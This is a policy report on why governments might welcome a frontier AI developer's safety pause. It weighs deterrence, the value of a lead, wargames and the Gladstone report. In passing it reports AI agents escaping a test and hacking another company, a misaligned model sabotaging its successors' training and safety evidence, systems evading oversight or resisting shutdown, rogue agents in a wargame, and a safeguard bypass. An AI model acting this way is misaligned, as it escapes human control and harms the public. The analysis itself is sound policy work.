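# National-security grounds on which governments might welcome an AI safety pause

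## What the dispute is about and what would count as a welcome

An AI safety pause is an AI developer's decision to stop or delay the training, internal use or release of a model for safety reasons. The developers here are those that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. In the United States they are mainly Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. The triggering finding is the test result or incident that a developer gives as its reason for pausing.

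Many people expect governments to react badly to an AI safety pause. According to this backlash thesis, a pause gives an advantage to China, or to less careful companies at home, and officials respond by moving contracts, computing power and political favour to whoever keeps going. Opponents of the thesis answer that the response depends on the finding that prompted the pause. If a developer stops because its model could help someone build a biological weapon, or because its AI agents broke out of a test, the danger is to the state as well as to the company, and security agencies have their own reasons to want the pause.

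### The backlash thesis

The thesis combines a claim about competition with a claim about officials. Many people, including AI developers, accept the claim about competition. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that American labs and policymakers fear that slowing down alone would cede the frontier to China, where open-weight models (models that anyone may download and run) are closing the gap. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risk, concedes that if one developer paused while others went on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". *The Perils of Pausing AI*, a Washington Free Beacon opinion piece, makes a military argument that a country that holds back its own companies is disarming alone, and that with cyberattacks already commonplace,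 no sane leader would give up advanced cyber tools and hope that someone else would punish an attacker.

The claim is that officials would act on this fear, and would act against the company that paused. The usual early example comes from the Pentagon. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, published an open letter calling on all labs to pause training runs for six months. John Sherman, then the Pentagon's chief information officer, publicly rejected the idea at least twice. In Baltimore on 3 May he said that "if we stop, guess who's not going to stop: potential adversaries overseas" (DefenseScoop, *Pentagon CIO and CDAO*, 2023). Craig Martell, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told the same audience that the country would lose its leadership if it paused for six months. *Pentagon won't pause pursuit of AI, CIO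 Sherman says* (Demarest, 2023) reports that three weeks later, in St. Louis, Sherman answered "No" on behalf of both the Department of Defense and the intelligence community, and said a pause risked ceding dominance in AI to China or Russia.

This refusal proves less than it seems to. Sherman was answering a letter based on general worry about the technology, not a test result that a lab had brought to him. The letter also asked every lab to stop, so he was rejecting something broader than a pause by one company. According to reports of the two speeches, he did not threaten any company that stopped. None did, which Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, attributes to the labs' lack of confidence that the others would follow. Martell described himself as "scared to death" of generative AI. He dismissed the *Terminator* scenario but feared that people would trust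 the models too much when the providers had not built in safeguards and the Pentagon could not validate the output.

In February 2026, OpenAI announced a deal to supply AI models for the Pentagon's classified systems hours after the department had designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and stripped it of its military contracts, as Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune. So officials can shift business to a rival within a day. But the dispute was over terms of use. Kahn (2026) later explained in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that Anthropic wanted to keep its models out of autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted to use them for any lawful purpose. The episode supports the backlash thesis on how fast officials can punish a company, but it is little evidence of whether a safety finding would provoke them to do it.

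### Findings that describe a danger to the state

The opposing claim has some official backing in Britain. In October 2025 Ken McCallum, the head of the domestic security service MI5, included in his annual threat update the possible future risk from autonomous AI systems "which may evade human oversight and control". The House of Lords Library reproduced his words in a briefing for a debate in January 2026. McCallum said that he was not forecasting Hollywood scenarios, but that ignoring the potential for harm would be reckless. He wanted the security services to think about defence against such systems, but did not ask any company to pause.

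He was describing loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot reliably stop or correct it. The House of Lords Library, following the *International AI Safety Report* of 2025, distinguishes a passive form from an active one. In the passive form, people stop supervising the system properly because its decisions are too fast or opaque to follow, or because they trust it too much. In the active form, the system undermines control, either because someone built it to do so or because its goals differ from those its developers intended.

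Uplift is how much an AI model adds to a person's ability to do a harmful task, compared with the other tools available. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a weapon with the potential for catastrophic damage. It crosses the higher one if it can replace the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit to develop a new weapon. Connor Martin was deputy director of the US Treasury's committee on foreign investment before he joined the Council on Foreign Relations. In September 2026, he called attempts to use Anthropic's Claude for research that could aid bioweapons "exactly the kind of misuse of AI that we worried about" in government (*Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling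 for Restraint*). He was speaking for himself, as a former official.

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals a copy can run the model without the company's filters or monitoring. For this reason, Anthropic considers both what customers could do with a dangerous model through the company's products and what a thief could do with the weights. A developer that cancels a release still has to guard the weights on its servers.

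### What a developer can pause, alone or with others

A pause in training delays the next model but does nothing about models that already exist. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company paused training in July 2026 after its agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (reported by Axios).

A pause in release keeps a finished model from the public. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos, which can find and exploit hidden flaws in widely used software. During such a pause, the developer can still run the model and show it to the government or chosen partners.

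A pause in internal use means that the developer's own staff stop working with the model. It gets the least attention of the three and could disrupt the developer's work the most. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May. The case for stopping internal use is that a misaligned model (one whose aims differ from its developers') has its best chance of sabotage inside the company, where it could interfere with the training of its successors and with the evidence about their safety.

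Any of these can be a unilateral pause, by one developer while its rivals continue, or part of a coordinated slowdown that several developers or states accept. Anthropic judged in the same essay that a unilateral pause is achievable at once but would mainly "change who the front-runner is". A coordinated pause would need well-resourced labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions and verify that the others had stopped. Someone would have to decide what triggers the pause, what lifts it and who adjudicates. Training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and a developer that cheats may take the lead. Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if the other leading developers verifiably did so too. Its earlier safety policy had committed it to reduce its own risks to acceptable levels whatever its rivals did. Since February 2026 its list of unconditional promises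 has been shorter. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the list includes a set level of protection for models that could help with chemical or biological weapons.

Some designs fall in between. *Coordinated Pausing*, by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, proposes that when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses work on it and other developers, once notified, pause work on similar models. The developers investigate and reduce the danger, then resume when the model meets agreed safety thresholds. Martin distinguishes pausing from "pacing", which means slowing development enough for safeguards to catch up. He thinks an indefinite pause is impractical because the industry believes somebody will build whatever can be built.

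The backlash thesis concerns unilateral pauses. The 2026 calls to slow down asked Washington to support an international effort (employees' letter, quoted in Fortune, 2026). Official sympathy for those calls does not refute the thesis, because an official can favour a coordinated slowdown and still resent a company that stops by itself.

### Degrees of welcome

"Welcome" can mean anything from a shrug to a legal order. In rough order of strength, officials might:

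1. tolerate the pause, so that the developer keeps its contracts and its standing
2. credit the reason, by saying publicly that the finding is real or by repeating the test and getting the same result
3. protect the developer from commercial loss, for instance by keeping up its contracts while a product is off the market
4. extend the pause to rivals, by persuasion, a common testing standard or a statute
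5. order a pause themselves, whether or not the developer wanted one.

If governments merely tolerated a pause, that would be enough to refute the strict form of the backlash thesis. They would count as welcoming it only if officials at least found the reason for it credible, and some people do not. The Internet Governance Project (2026), responding to Anthropic's June essay, observed that three years after the 2023 letter humans were still around and unemployment stood at 4.3%. An official who thinks the same way will see a pause only as falling behind rivals.

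Antitrust law complicates both protecting a developer that pauses and extending its pause to competitors. A company that pauses by itself runs little risk, Felstead explains, because the offence requires an agreement. Competitors who formally agree to stop developing products may be restricting output, which American courts ordinarily condemn whatever the reasons. They would also face triple damages and lawsuits from state attorneys general. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could reduce the risk with new guidance. A law requiring developers to stop at specified capability thresholds would largely remove it, because they would be obeying a statute rather than agreeing with one another.

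The degrees of welcome do not always occur together. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic disabled both for everyone. Kahn reported that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. An order to stop is the strongest item on the list, but this one did not protect Anthropic or apply to its rivals. Anthropic said the same method would draw similar abilities out of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which faced no such control. Some observers saw the order as further punishment of a company the administration already disliked. A government can therefore halt a model on security grounds while being hostile to its developer.

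### Which part of the government

The White House wants both security and speed. On 21 May 2026 President Trump declined to sign a draft order on AI security, telling reporters he did not want to do "anything that's going to get in the way of that lead" over China (PBS). Twelve days later he signed a revised version, Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It lets developers volunteer their most capable models for a government review of up to 30 days before trusted partners receive them, but gives officials no authority to require a licence.

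The Pentagon's technology offices are customers for AI. Emil Michael, the undersecretary for research and engineering, said in September 2025 that he wanted AI on three million desktops within six or nine months, according to Defense One's *Pentagon CTO wants AI on every desktop in 6 to 9 months* (2025). A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 directed national security agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff. It also required those systems to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A pause in release would delay the tools these offices want, but a finding that a model cannot be controlled ought to matter to them as buyers.

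The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, is also part of the Pentagon. Under the order, its director uses classified tests of cyber capability to decide which models count as covered frontier models, which are subject to the voluntary review. A model would not qualify if its only known danger was biological or was that it might escape its operators' control.

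Biological and chemical risks fall to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), CAISI also covers cyber risks and tests models before release under voluntary agreements with the major developers. Commerce also issued the June export-control directive, so the department whose testers rely on developers' consent can also force a model off the market.

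Homeland security agencies have to deal with the consequences of a model's release. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) defends civilian federal networks and helps rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, so it has an interest in keeping a powerful hacking model from criminals. But the White House also told it to help defenders get such models where appropriate, so delaying public release while giving defenders early access probably suits it better than halting all use.

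Unlike these bodies, Congress can make testing compulsory or write a duty to stop into law. In July 2026, the Congressional Research Service told members they could keep the voluntary approach or require tests of certain models before release. Congress also controls funding, and the order came with no new funds.

### The evidence

Reports written for governments, such as the one the State Department commissioned from the firm Gladstone AI, show how advisers describe the danger in security terms, but officials are free to ignore them. Capability tests measure uplift more directly, but a model that scores high on hacking is a useful weapon as well as a hazard, so the NSA and CISA may interpret the score differently. When agents break out of a test and into another company's systems, the danger is no longer hypothetical, though an agency may blame one company's carelessness and see no reason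 for anyone to pause. Congress has left a long public record of bills and hearings, but the people who produced it do not run the agencies.

How the US government handled risky models in 2026 is the best evidence of what officials actually do. But there are few cases, and Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon complicates those involving its models. OpenAI's training pause in July did not involve that dispute, but it followed a break-in at another company, so it is hard to separate officials' reactions to the pause from their reactions to the break-in.

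## When a pause serves a state's security

A government need not care about AI safety for its own sake to want a developer to pause. It only has to expect that the pause will spare the country more harm than the lost time will cost. In symbols, a state gains from a pause if

r × q × H > c × p

Here H is the harm the state would suffer if the danger behind the triggering finding came about, and q is the probability of that harm if work continues. A pause removes only part of the risk, and r is that part. The state loses c for each month of lead over its rivals that it gives up, and p is the length of the pause in months. H and c must be in the same unit, such as money or an official's rough sense of strategic position.

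For illustration, if H is 1,000, q is 2%, r is 0.5, c is 2 and p is 3, the benefit is 10 and the cost is 6, so the pause is welcome. If the developer's rivals will soon build the same thing, stopping one company removes less of the danger. With r at 0.2, the benefit falls to 4 and the pause is no longer worth it, even though the finding is the same.

With the other starting values fixed, the pause stops being worthwhile if r drops below 0.3, if the pause lasts longer than five months, or if officials put the probability of harm below 1.2%. Two officials who agree on everything else could still disagree about the pause because one of them thinks the company is exaggerating.

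Whether a pause serves a state's security also depends on the kind of pause. A pause in training loses roughly a month of lead for every month it lasts. A pause in release sacrifices less of the lead because work on the model can go on, but it does nothing about theft or about sabotage inside the company. A pause in internal use addresses the sabotage but means losing a lot of work. A coordinated slowdown improves both sides of the inequality, raising r because rivals stop as well and lowering c because nobody gains ground.

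### Four questions about a finding

Officials will seldom have figures for any of these quantities. They can still ask four questions about a finding that a developer brings to them:

1. Does the harm fall on our own country? If it does, H is large.
2. Would any developer's next model show it? If so, r is small for a unilateral pause, because the danger arrives anyway.
3. Can we check it ourselves? An agency that can repeat the test has its own estimate of q and need not trust a company that may want publicity.
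4. Can we use the capability? If so, a pause takes away something the agency wants, and c is large.

If other developers' models have the same flaw, a pause by one company is less useful, but the finding becomes a warning about the technology, which gives the state a reason to extend the pause to all developers. If only one company's model has the flaw, that company's pause removes most of the danger, and officials can treat the matter as the company's own mistake.

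A model that teaches amateurs to make biological weapons endangers its own country, since an epidemic crosses borders, and is of little use to a state that has given up such weapons. Checking whether a model has this ability is harder, because it takes specialists and sometimes laboratory work. Other developers' next models would probably have the same ability, so the case for a common rule is stronger than the case for a unilateral pause. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a 2025 collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argues that the most worrying effect of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most mental tasks) would be to put weapons of mass destruction within reach of individuals and small groups. He thinks this kind of danger deserves more attention than the race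 itself. He writes that the United States and China could share an interest in preventing it, although the peaceful uses of the same technology would make prevention very difficult.

Cyber capability is different because the state wants it. Criminals could use a model's hacking skill against American hospitals and utilities, but the NSA, which can test that skill itself, also has a use for it. The agency would probably welcome a pause in release, which keeps the model from criminals, but dislike a pause in training or internal use.

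It is harder to judge whether a pause prompted by loss of control would serve a state's security. The harm could be very large and would cross borders, but officials disagree about how likely it is. Other developers' models are more likely to behave the same way if the cause lies in methods they all use than if it lies in one company's training. Much of the evidence is in the developer's own logs, so an agency may have to rely on the company's account. Armies do not want weapons that ignore orders, but an AI agent's autonomy makes it useful as well as dangerous.

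A finding that outsiders could steal a model's weights is more about the company's security than about the model. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, cites RAND experts who found that frontier developers are years away from reliably stopping sophisticated state attackers. Intelligence agencies know this subject well and can check such a finding. Pausing training while the company repairs its defences might even protect the national lead, because the company would not be building a model for a rival to steal. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) recommends that governments strengthen the protection of weights and of the techniques behind them.

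### Deterrence between states

The best-known strategic argument for limits on AI development starts from states' fear of each other. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's AI chief, argues that a state approaching superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all mental tasks, would put its rivals in danger. If the state kept control of the system, its rivals would face domination, and if it lost control, they would be in danger anyway. They would therefore have a motive to wreck the project first. They could start with spying and covert interference in training runs, then move to cyberattacks and finally to strikes on data centres. The paper calls this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear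 age.

If MAIM is correct, a government whose leading developer stops a dangerous training run is safer both from the model and from anyone who might have bombed the facility to stop it.

But Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect states to pause voluntarily. They argue that a moratorium triggered by dangerous capabilities would fail because militaries want those capabilities. They also think states may tolerate a double-digit percentage risk of losing control. The objection about militaries is strong for hacking but weak for biological uplift. For loss of control, it depends on whether leaders fear a rival more than the AI, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect that some will.

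Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, is sympathetic to the MAIM argument. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, he splits it into three steps and estimates the probability of each. He thinks there is about a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If so, he thinks it 60% likely that China will take action that delays American AI by at least six months. If it does, he thinks it 60% likely that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. These are one analyst's guesses, and multiplying them gives about a 25% chance that all three steps hold.

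Delaney notes in passing that Washington could avoid appearing to give in to China by saying that it was slowing down because of its own safety worries. A developer's finding that triggered a safety pause would then be politically convenient, since it would give a government a respectable reason for a slowdown that a threat had already pushed it towards.

Critics at RAND replied within the month. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, by Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), warned that early attacks based on poor intelligence could start a war. It also argued that a threatened state would gain little by stopping, since halting its programme would leave it about as badly off as having the programme destroyed. In a later essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr adds that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland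 without nuclear weapons, and that there is no obvious moment to attack. He and his colleagues feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side watching the other almost to the point of paranoia.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answer that most of these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without their theory. One line that they say would justify sabotage is a huge fleet of AI systems designing the next generation of AI with no people involved. They do not think the line has to be exact. American generals have never specified which cyberattack on the power grid would bring a nuclear response, and nobody has tested the threshold. A state determined to race would at least have to spend heavily on protecting its data centres, and might choose less risky methods.

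This answers the complaint about vague thresholds fairly well but the point about halting less well, because a state that expects sabotage can harden its AI projects instead of stopping them. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which is friendlier to deterrence than RAND's critics are, recognises that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only missile strikes would be left as a threat, and the situation would be dangerously unstable. The paper expects mutual deterrence to slow both sides down but considers a permanent halt implausible.

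Deterrence gives governments a reason to welcome a coordinated slowdown, but only a weak reason to welcome a unilateral pause. It would also make them suspicious of each other's pauses, since training runs are easy to hide.

### How much a lead is worth

The cost side of the inequality depends on what a state loses by being second. RAND's main paper on the subject lists being first as only one of several concerns. Jim Mitre, who wrote it with Joel Predd, presented it to a Senate Armed Services subcommittee in March 2025. In that testimony, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) lists them:

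- a sudden "wonder weapon", such as a cyberattack that disables an enemy's ability to reply in kind
- a broader shift in the balance of power as armed forces adopt AGI
- nonexperts who gain the ability to make dangerous weapons, with AI as a "malicious mentor"
- AI systems that act as independent agents and may resist being turned off
- instability as countries race and misjudge one another.

A pause by one American developer would help with the problems of nonexperts and independent agents, at least those involving its own model. It might make the first two problems worse if China kept going. The research company NSI (2025), summarising Mitre's views, reports that progress on one problem could unintentionally aggravate another. His testimony does not rank the five problems, so it does not directly answer whether to welcome a pause. But he says that the history of military innovation favours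 whoever adopts a technology well over whoever invents it. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* takes the same view and compares the contest to a marathon of spreading AI through the economy. If adoption matters more than invention, losing a few months at the frontier would do less harm.

Fearon doubts that the wonder weapon is possible. To escape nuclear retaliation, an attacker would have to find and disable nearly every warhead at once, without being able to rehearse the operation. The defender could use decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks, or smuggle bombs into the attacker's cities in advance. If he is right, the first country to reach AGI still could not safely invade a nuclear power, and c is smaller than talk of a race implies. His essay does not settle how large H is for loss of control, because he says he has no considered view on AI systems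 that act independently.

In the opening essay of Kreps and colleagues' collection, Sarah Kreps comes close to the opposite conclusion. She thinks the danger lies in a long period when states cannot tell how far their rivals have got, and that moving quickly and openly towards AGI would be safer than dragging it out. On this view, a pause has the hidden drawback of prolonging that uncertainty. Yet her argument relies on published evaluations and other visible signs of progress, and a developer that pauses and publishes its finding provides such a sign. She also put full AGI 15 to 30 years away, and if it is much closer, moving quickly would shorten the dangerous period by less.

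A lead in AI is worth less if rivals can copy the leader's models. Brundage expects other states to be close behind the United States even if it stays ahead, because they can steal frontier models and will be limited mainly by the computing power they have to run them. They may not need to steal a model at all. Through distillation, they can train a cheaper model to imitate its answers, which requires only ordinary access to it. Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, calls distillation a major reason why the gap between the top American and Chinese models on one public leaderboard shrank from 17% in 2023 to 2.7%.

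Suppose, again for illustration, that half the value of each month of lead leaks to rivals in these ways. Then c falls from 2 to 1 and the loss from a three-month pause is 3, so even the smaller benefit of 4 justifies the pause. Copying may also raise r, because a rival that follows by imitation cannot copy a model that nobody has trained or distil one that nobody has released. This weakens the usual objection that rivals will build the dangerous systems anyway.

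The security benefit depends on which kind of pause the developer chooses. A pause in release stops distillation by outsiders but leaves a finished model on the company's servers, where spies could steal it. A rival would then have the capability while the developer's own customers did not, which a security agency would consider among the worst outcomes. Protecting the model also creates a difficulty for supporters of MAIM, because their theory works best when rivals can see into each other's projects and sabotage them. Delaney points out that someone who preferred that world would advise developers not to seek the highest level of cybersecurity. An agency worried about stolen weights would advise developers to seek it.

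Elbaum wants the Pentagon to place liaison staff inside frontier companies and, when those staff spot a breakthrough, to arrange a staggered release that gives the military exclusive access first. His reason is to stay ahead of China, and he does not mention the model being unsafe. His proposal is still useful to anyone defending a pause in release, because it would keep a finished model off the public market for a while, as a safety pause would, and the Pentagon would benefit.

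The main counter-argument is that even a short lead may be decisive. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford disputes the claim that the first state with superintelligence could use it to build still better AI and military technology, until it could overpower even rivals with nuclear weapons. When he and Delaney objected that the United States and China were probably only months apart, Hendrycks and Khoja replied that a few months might be enough, because once AI systems do all the research on their successors, the leader could advance faster than anyone could copy it. They quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage".

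The inequality leaves this out because it assigns every month of lead the same value. Suppose that a three-month pause adds one percentage point to the chance that a rival becomes permanently dominant, and that an official considers this outcome as bad as the original catastrophe, at 1,000. The expected harm from the pause then rises from 6 to 16, which exceeds its benefit of 10. Anyone who believes in a decisive lead can reject almost any unilateral pause by assuming a small change in the odds like this one.

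There are two replies. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many small, uneven steps, with no single moment at which one country could impose its will. He adds that most reports on official thinking in China describe a gradual contest in which applying AI matters as much as having the best model. The second reply comes from Hendrycks and Khoja, who believe that fully automated AI research would make a short lead decisive. They say it is also a plausible way to lose control of the result. If racing through that stage doubled q from 2% to 4%, the benefit of a pause would rise to 20 and again exceed the cost of 16. The prospect of a decisive lead therefore raises both the cost of a pause and the chance of a mistake. Hendrycks and Khoja note that most projections put the time from automated research to superintelligence at months to years. A three-month pause would matter a great deal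 if that transition took months, but rather little if it took years.

Several opponents of racing do not want a pause either. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, consider an all-out race a serious danger to the United States, but they would prepare the country to survive the transition without restricting its pace. Mazarr also wants continued investment so that America does not fall decisively behind. RAND argued in a July 2026 study that countries that lose the sprint may pull ahead later if they withstand AI's failures better. This makes losing the lead less alarming, but the study does not recommend it. The National Institute for Public Policy, a think tank, is more hostile to a pause because it believes that Beijing knows it is behind on the best models and chips and would benefit if everyone else slowed down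 while it sped up.

### Officials in simulated crises

Exercises give some idea of how officials might weigh all this under pressure. RAND runs two-hour sessions in which participants play the president's most senior security advisers and respond to an AI crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future. Girven, of RAND, says it ran 52 sessions across nine scenarios in a year.

The most relevant scenario is Robot Insurgency, which Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) describe in *Infinite Potential*. They ran it four times over two months from spring 2025, with 50 players in all. Seventeen were current or former government officials, seven of them at the most senior level, and the rest were analysts. In the first round, a cyberattack took over vehicles, drones, robots and utilities, and killed 26 people in Los Angeles. The players did not know who was behind it. In the second round, set a week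 later, they learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack and were spreading through computer networks worldwide.

The players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to move first to forestall Chinese action in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If an AI had escaped control, they thought they needed China's help quickly to lock down networks. They could not do both. In every run, players said that cooperation with China would be vital against such an AI, and Smith and colleagues report that players wished they had a back channel to Beijing. A loss-of-control event, once confirmed, could therefore turn the main rival into a partner. This is encouraging for a coordinated slowdown, but it came only after a deadly attack and a week of doubt.

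The measures the players wanted give less support to a pause by developers. They wanted to isolate compromised data centres, shut down vulnerable machines and attack the rogue AI, if necessary with electromagnetic pulse weapons that destroy electronics. None of the seven capabilities or five plans in the report includes a halt to training new models. In every run, at least some players saw the danger as a threat to the state but still wanted a plan to keep developing AI during the crisis, because they would need it for cyberdefence.

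A second RAND scenario, Two Moonshots, examined the fear of losing the race to AGI. In the exercise, which Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) ran six times, players heard that China had begun a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within a year, and then that an American company claimed to have crossed the threshold to AGI and wanted government support. Players who believed that the first to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured more aggressive responses. Those who worried more about the dangers of AI itself were willing to give up some of the American advantage in exchange for an understanding with China. Predd and colleagues report that players wanted the government to be able to assess quickly whether being first to AGI would bring a lasting advantage.

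European officials faced a problem closer to the one a pause would create. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in which 15 to 20 senior officials in each of Germany, the Netherlands and France played cabinet ministers. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional frontier model built with public money, for large-scale cyberattacks. The danger was misuse rather than loss of control, but the officials faced several of the questions that a finding about either would raise. Acting against the developer meant admitting their own failure and damaging a national asset. They had no reliable way to assess the model and depended on what the company chose to tell them.

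Then the organisers introduced a rival open-weight model with the same abilities and few safeguards. The governments could no longer control the danger through their influence over the first company. In the inequality, r falls from 0.5 to 0.2. The officials concluded that they needed their own technical staff to evaluate AI risks, and international arrangements that could start quickly, because negotiating during the crisis took too long.

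None of these exercises began with a company that had stopped work because of a worrying test. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* describes a scenario that came closer, built on ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss-of-control incident at a frontier lab. If a developer paused in time, officials would have to judge an early and disputed warning. RAND's players faced a confirmed disaster, which makes cooperation look more natural than it might be a month earlier.

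The games are most useful for identifying what officials will argue about and what they will wish they had prepared. They cannot show how often governments would welcome a pause, because four or six runs are too few, RAND invited some players for their existing interest in AI, and the scenarios assume the danger is real. RAND's programme also takes money from donors who worry about catastrophic AI risk, such as Jaan Tallinn and Open Philanthropy, although RAND says donors do not influence its findings.

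The inequality shows which disagreement would change the answer, but nobody has measured q for loss of control, and a small change in the assumed odds of a decisive lead can reverse the result. It also leaves out political factors such as an agency's budget, a minister's embarrassment or a president's dislike of a particular company. A two-hour session omits some of these pressures too, since a player who gives up part of America's lead does not have to explain the decision to Congress.

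## The Gladstone report and other assessments written for governments

In October 2022, the State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation invited bids for a report to help it decide whether to add AI to the risks it monitors. The bureau's teams deal with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Gladstone AI, a four-person company that briefs officials on AI, won the $250,000 contract. TIME's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI* dates the commission to November, the month in which OpenAI released ChatGPT.

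Jeremie and Edouard Harris, the brothers who run Gladstone, needed some time to find an office that would accept responsibility for the problem. They told TIME that officials at their early briefings agreed the risks were significant but said another team or department was responsible. The report's third author, Mark Beall, had worked at the Defense Department.

They spent thirteen months on the work and consulted more than two hundred people from the American, British and Canadian governments, cloud providers, AI safety organisations and the frontier labs. In GZERO Media's *Avoiding extinction*, Jeremie Harris says the team also sought out people sceptical of the risks, and held workshops where government specialists in weapons of mass destruction tried to find faults in the analysis and recommendations. The resulting report, *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024), is dated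 26 February 2024. Its first page has a disclaimer that the views in it are not those of the State Department or the US government. A department official made the same point to CNN, according to Egan's *AI could pose ‘extinction-level’ threat to humans and the US must intervene*.

### From competition to catastrophe

Harris and colleagues begin with the race between labs to be first to AGI, which they define as AI that outperforms humans in every economically and strategically relevant domain. The winner would probably take most of the profits, so every lab has a strong reason to spend on capability and little reason to spend on safety or security measures that bring in no money.

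This leads to two dangers. The first is weaponization, the use of an AI system for a catastrophic biological, chemical or cyber attack, or in new weapons such as robot swarms. Poor security makes this more likely, because a foreign state could steal an American model and use it against the United States. The second is loss of control. According to VentureBeat's *Action plan long in the making provides policy guidelines*, a very capable system looks for effective ways to reach its goals, and gaining power and avoiding being switched off are effective for almost any goal.

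Both dangers grow as powerful AI models spread, because more people could use them in an attack and more organisations could lose control of the ones they build. This reasoning would have been familiar to the bureau that paid for the report, since nonproliferation officials treat the spread of a dangerous technology as a problem regardless of who has it.

The plan has five lines of effort:

1. Interim safeguards that the executive branch could introduce within one to three years: an AI Observatory to follow developments, a task force to oversee rules for developers, and export controls on the supply chain for advanced AI.
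2. Preparation inside government, with training for officials, a list of warning signs and contingency plans for AI incidents.
3. Federal funding for safety research and technical standards.
4. Legislation to create a licensing agency, the Frontier AI Systems Administration, and to make developers liable under civil and criminal law.
5. International law, an International AI Agency to check that countries comply, and joint supply-chain controls with allies.

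The fourth line is the most drastic. TIME reports that it would have Congress outlaw training a model with more than a set amount of computing power. Below that cap, developers of the most powerful models would need the agency's permission to train and release them. The agency could raise the cap as evidence of safety accumulated, or lower it if existing models turned out to have dangerous abilities. Publishing the weights of a powerful model might be punishable by jail.

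According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who went through the full document in *On the Gladstone Report* (2024), the emergency powers would let officials suspend a company's licence, order it to halt particular abilities or take precautions, and, in extreme cases, impose a general moratorium. A company could sue for its losses if the order later proved unjustified.

### The breakout timeline

The licensing thresholds are based on what Harris and colleagues call the AI breakout timeline, the time an actor would need to train a system equal to the current state of the art from scratch, under assumptions vetted by experts. Nuclear specialists use "breakout" similarly, for the time a country would need to make enough material for a bomb. The plan gives the example of a regime meant to keep everyone outside it at least 18 months from a GPT-4 equivalent, even under worst-case assumptions. Regulators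 would choose their own figure based on how much warning contingency planners needed.

In its simplest form, the calculation is

breakout time = computing operations needed ÷ (number of chips × useful operations per chip per second)

The following calculation uses round numbers that are not Gladstone's. Epoch, a research group, estimated that training GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations. Nvidia's H100 chip can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, and in practice a developer might get 40% of that. Eighteen months is about 47 million seconds. An actor with about 1,100 of these chips would therefore need 18 months to match GPT-4, and one with 2,200 would need nine. To maintain the 18 months, a government would have to keep unlicensed actors from assembling more than about 1,100 chips, which explains why the plan relies so heavily on controlling hardware.

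Better algorithms reduce the number of operations needed. If they halve that number, the actor with 1,100 chips also needs only nine months, and the government must either tighten the limit on chips or accept less warning. According to TIME, the Gladstone report addresses this problem by suggesting that the agency might block publication of research that makes training more efficient, while conceding that this could harm the American industry and prove unworkable. The report also warns that controlling chips might eventually stop working altogether.

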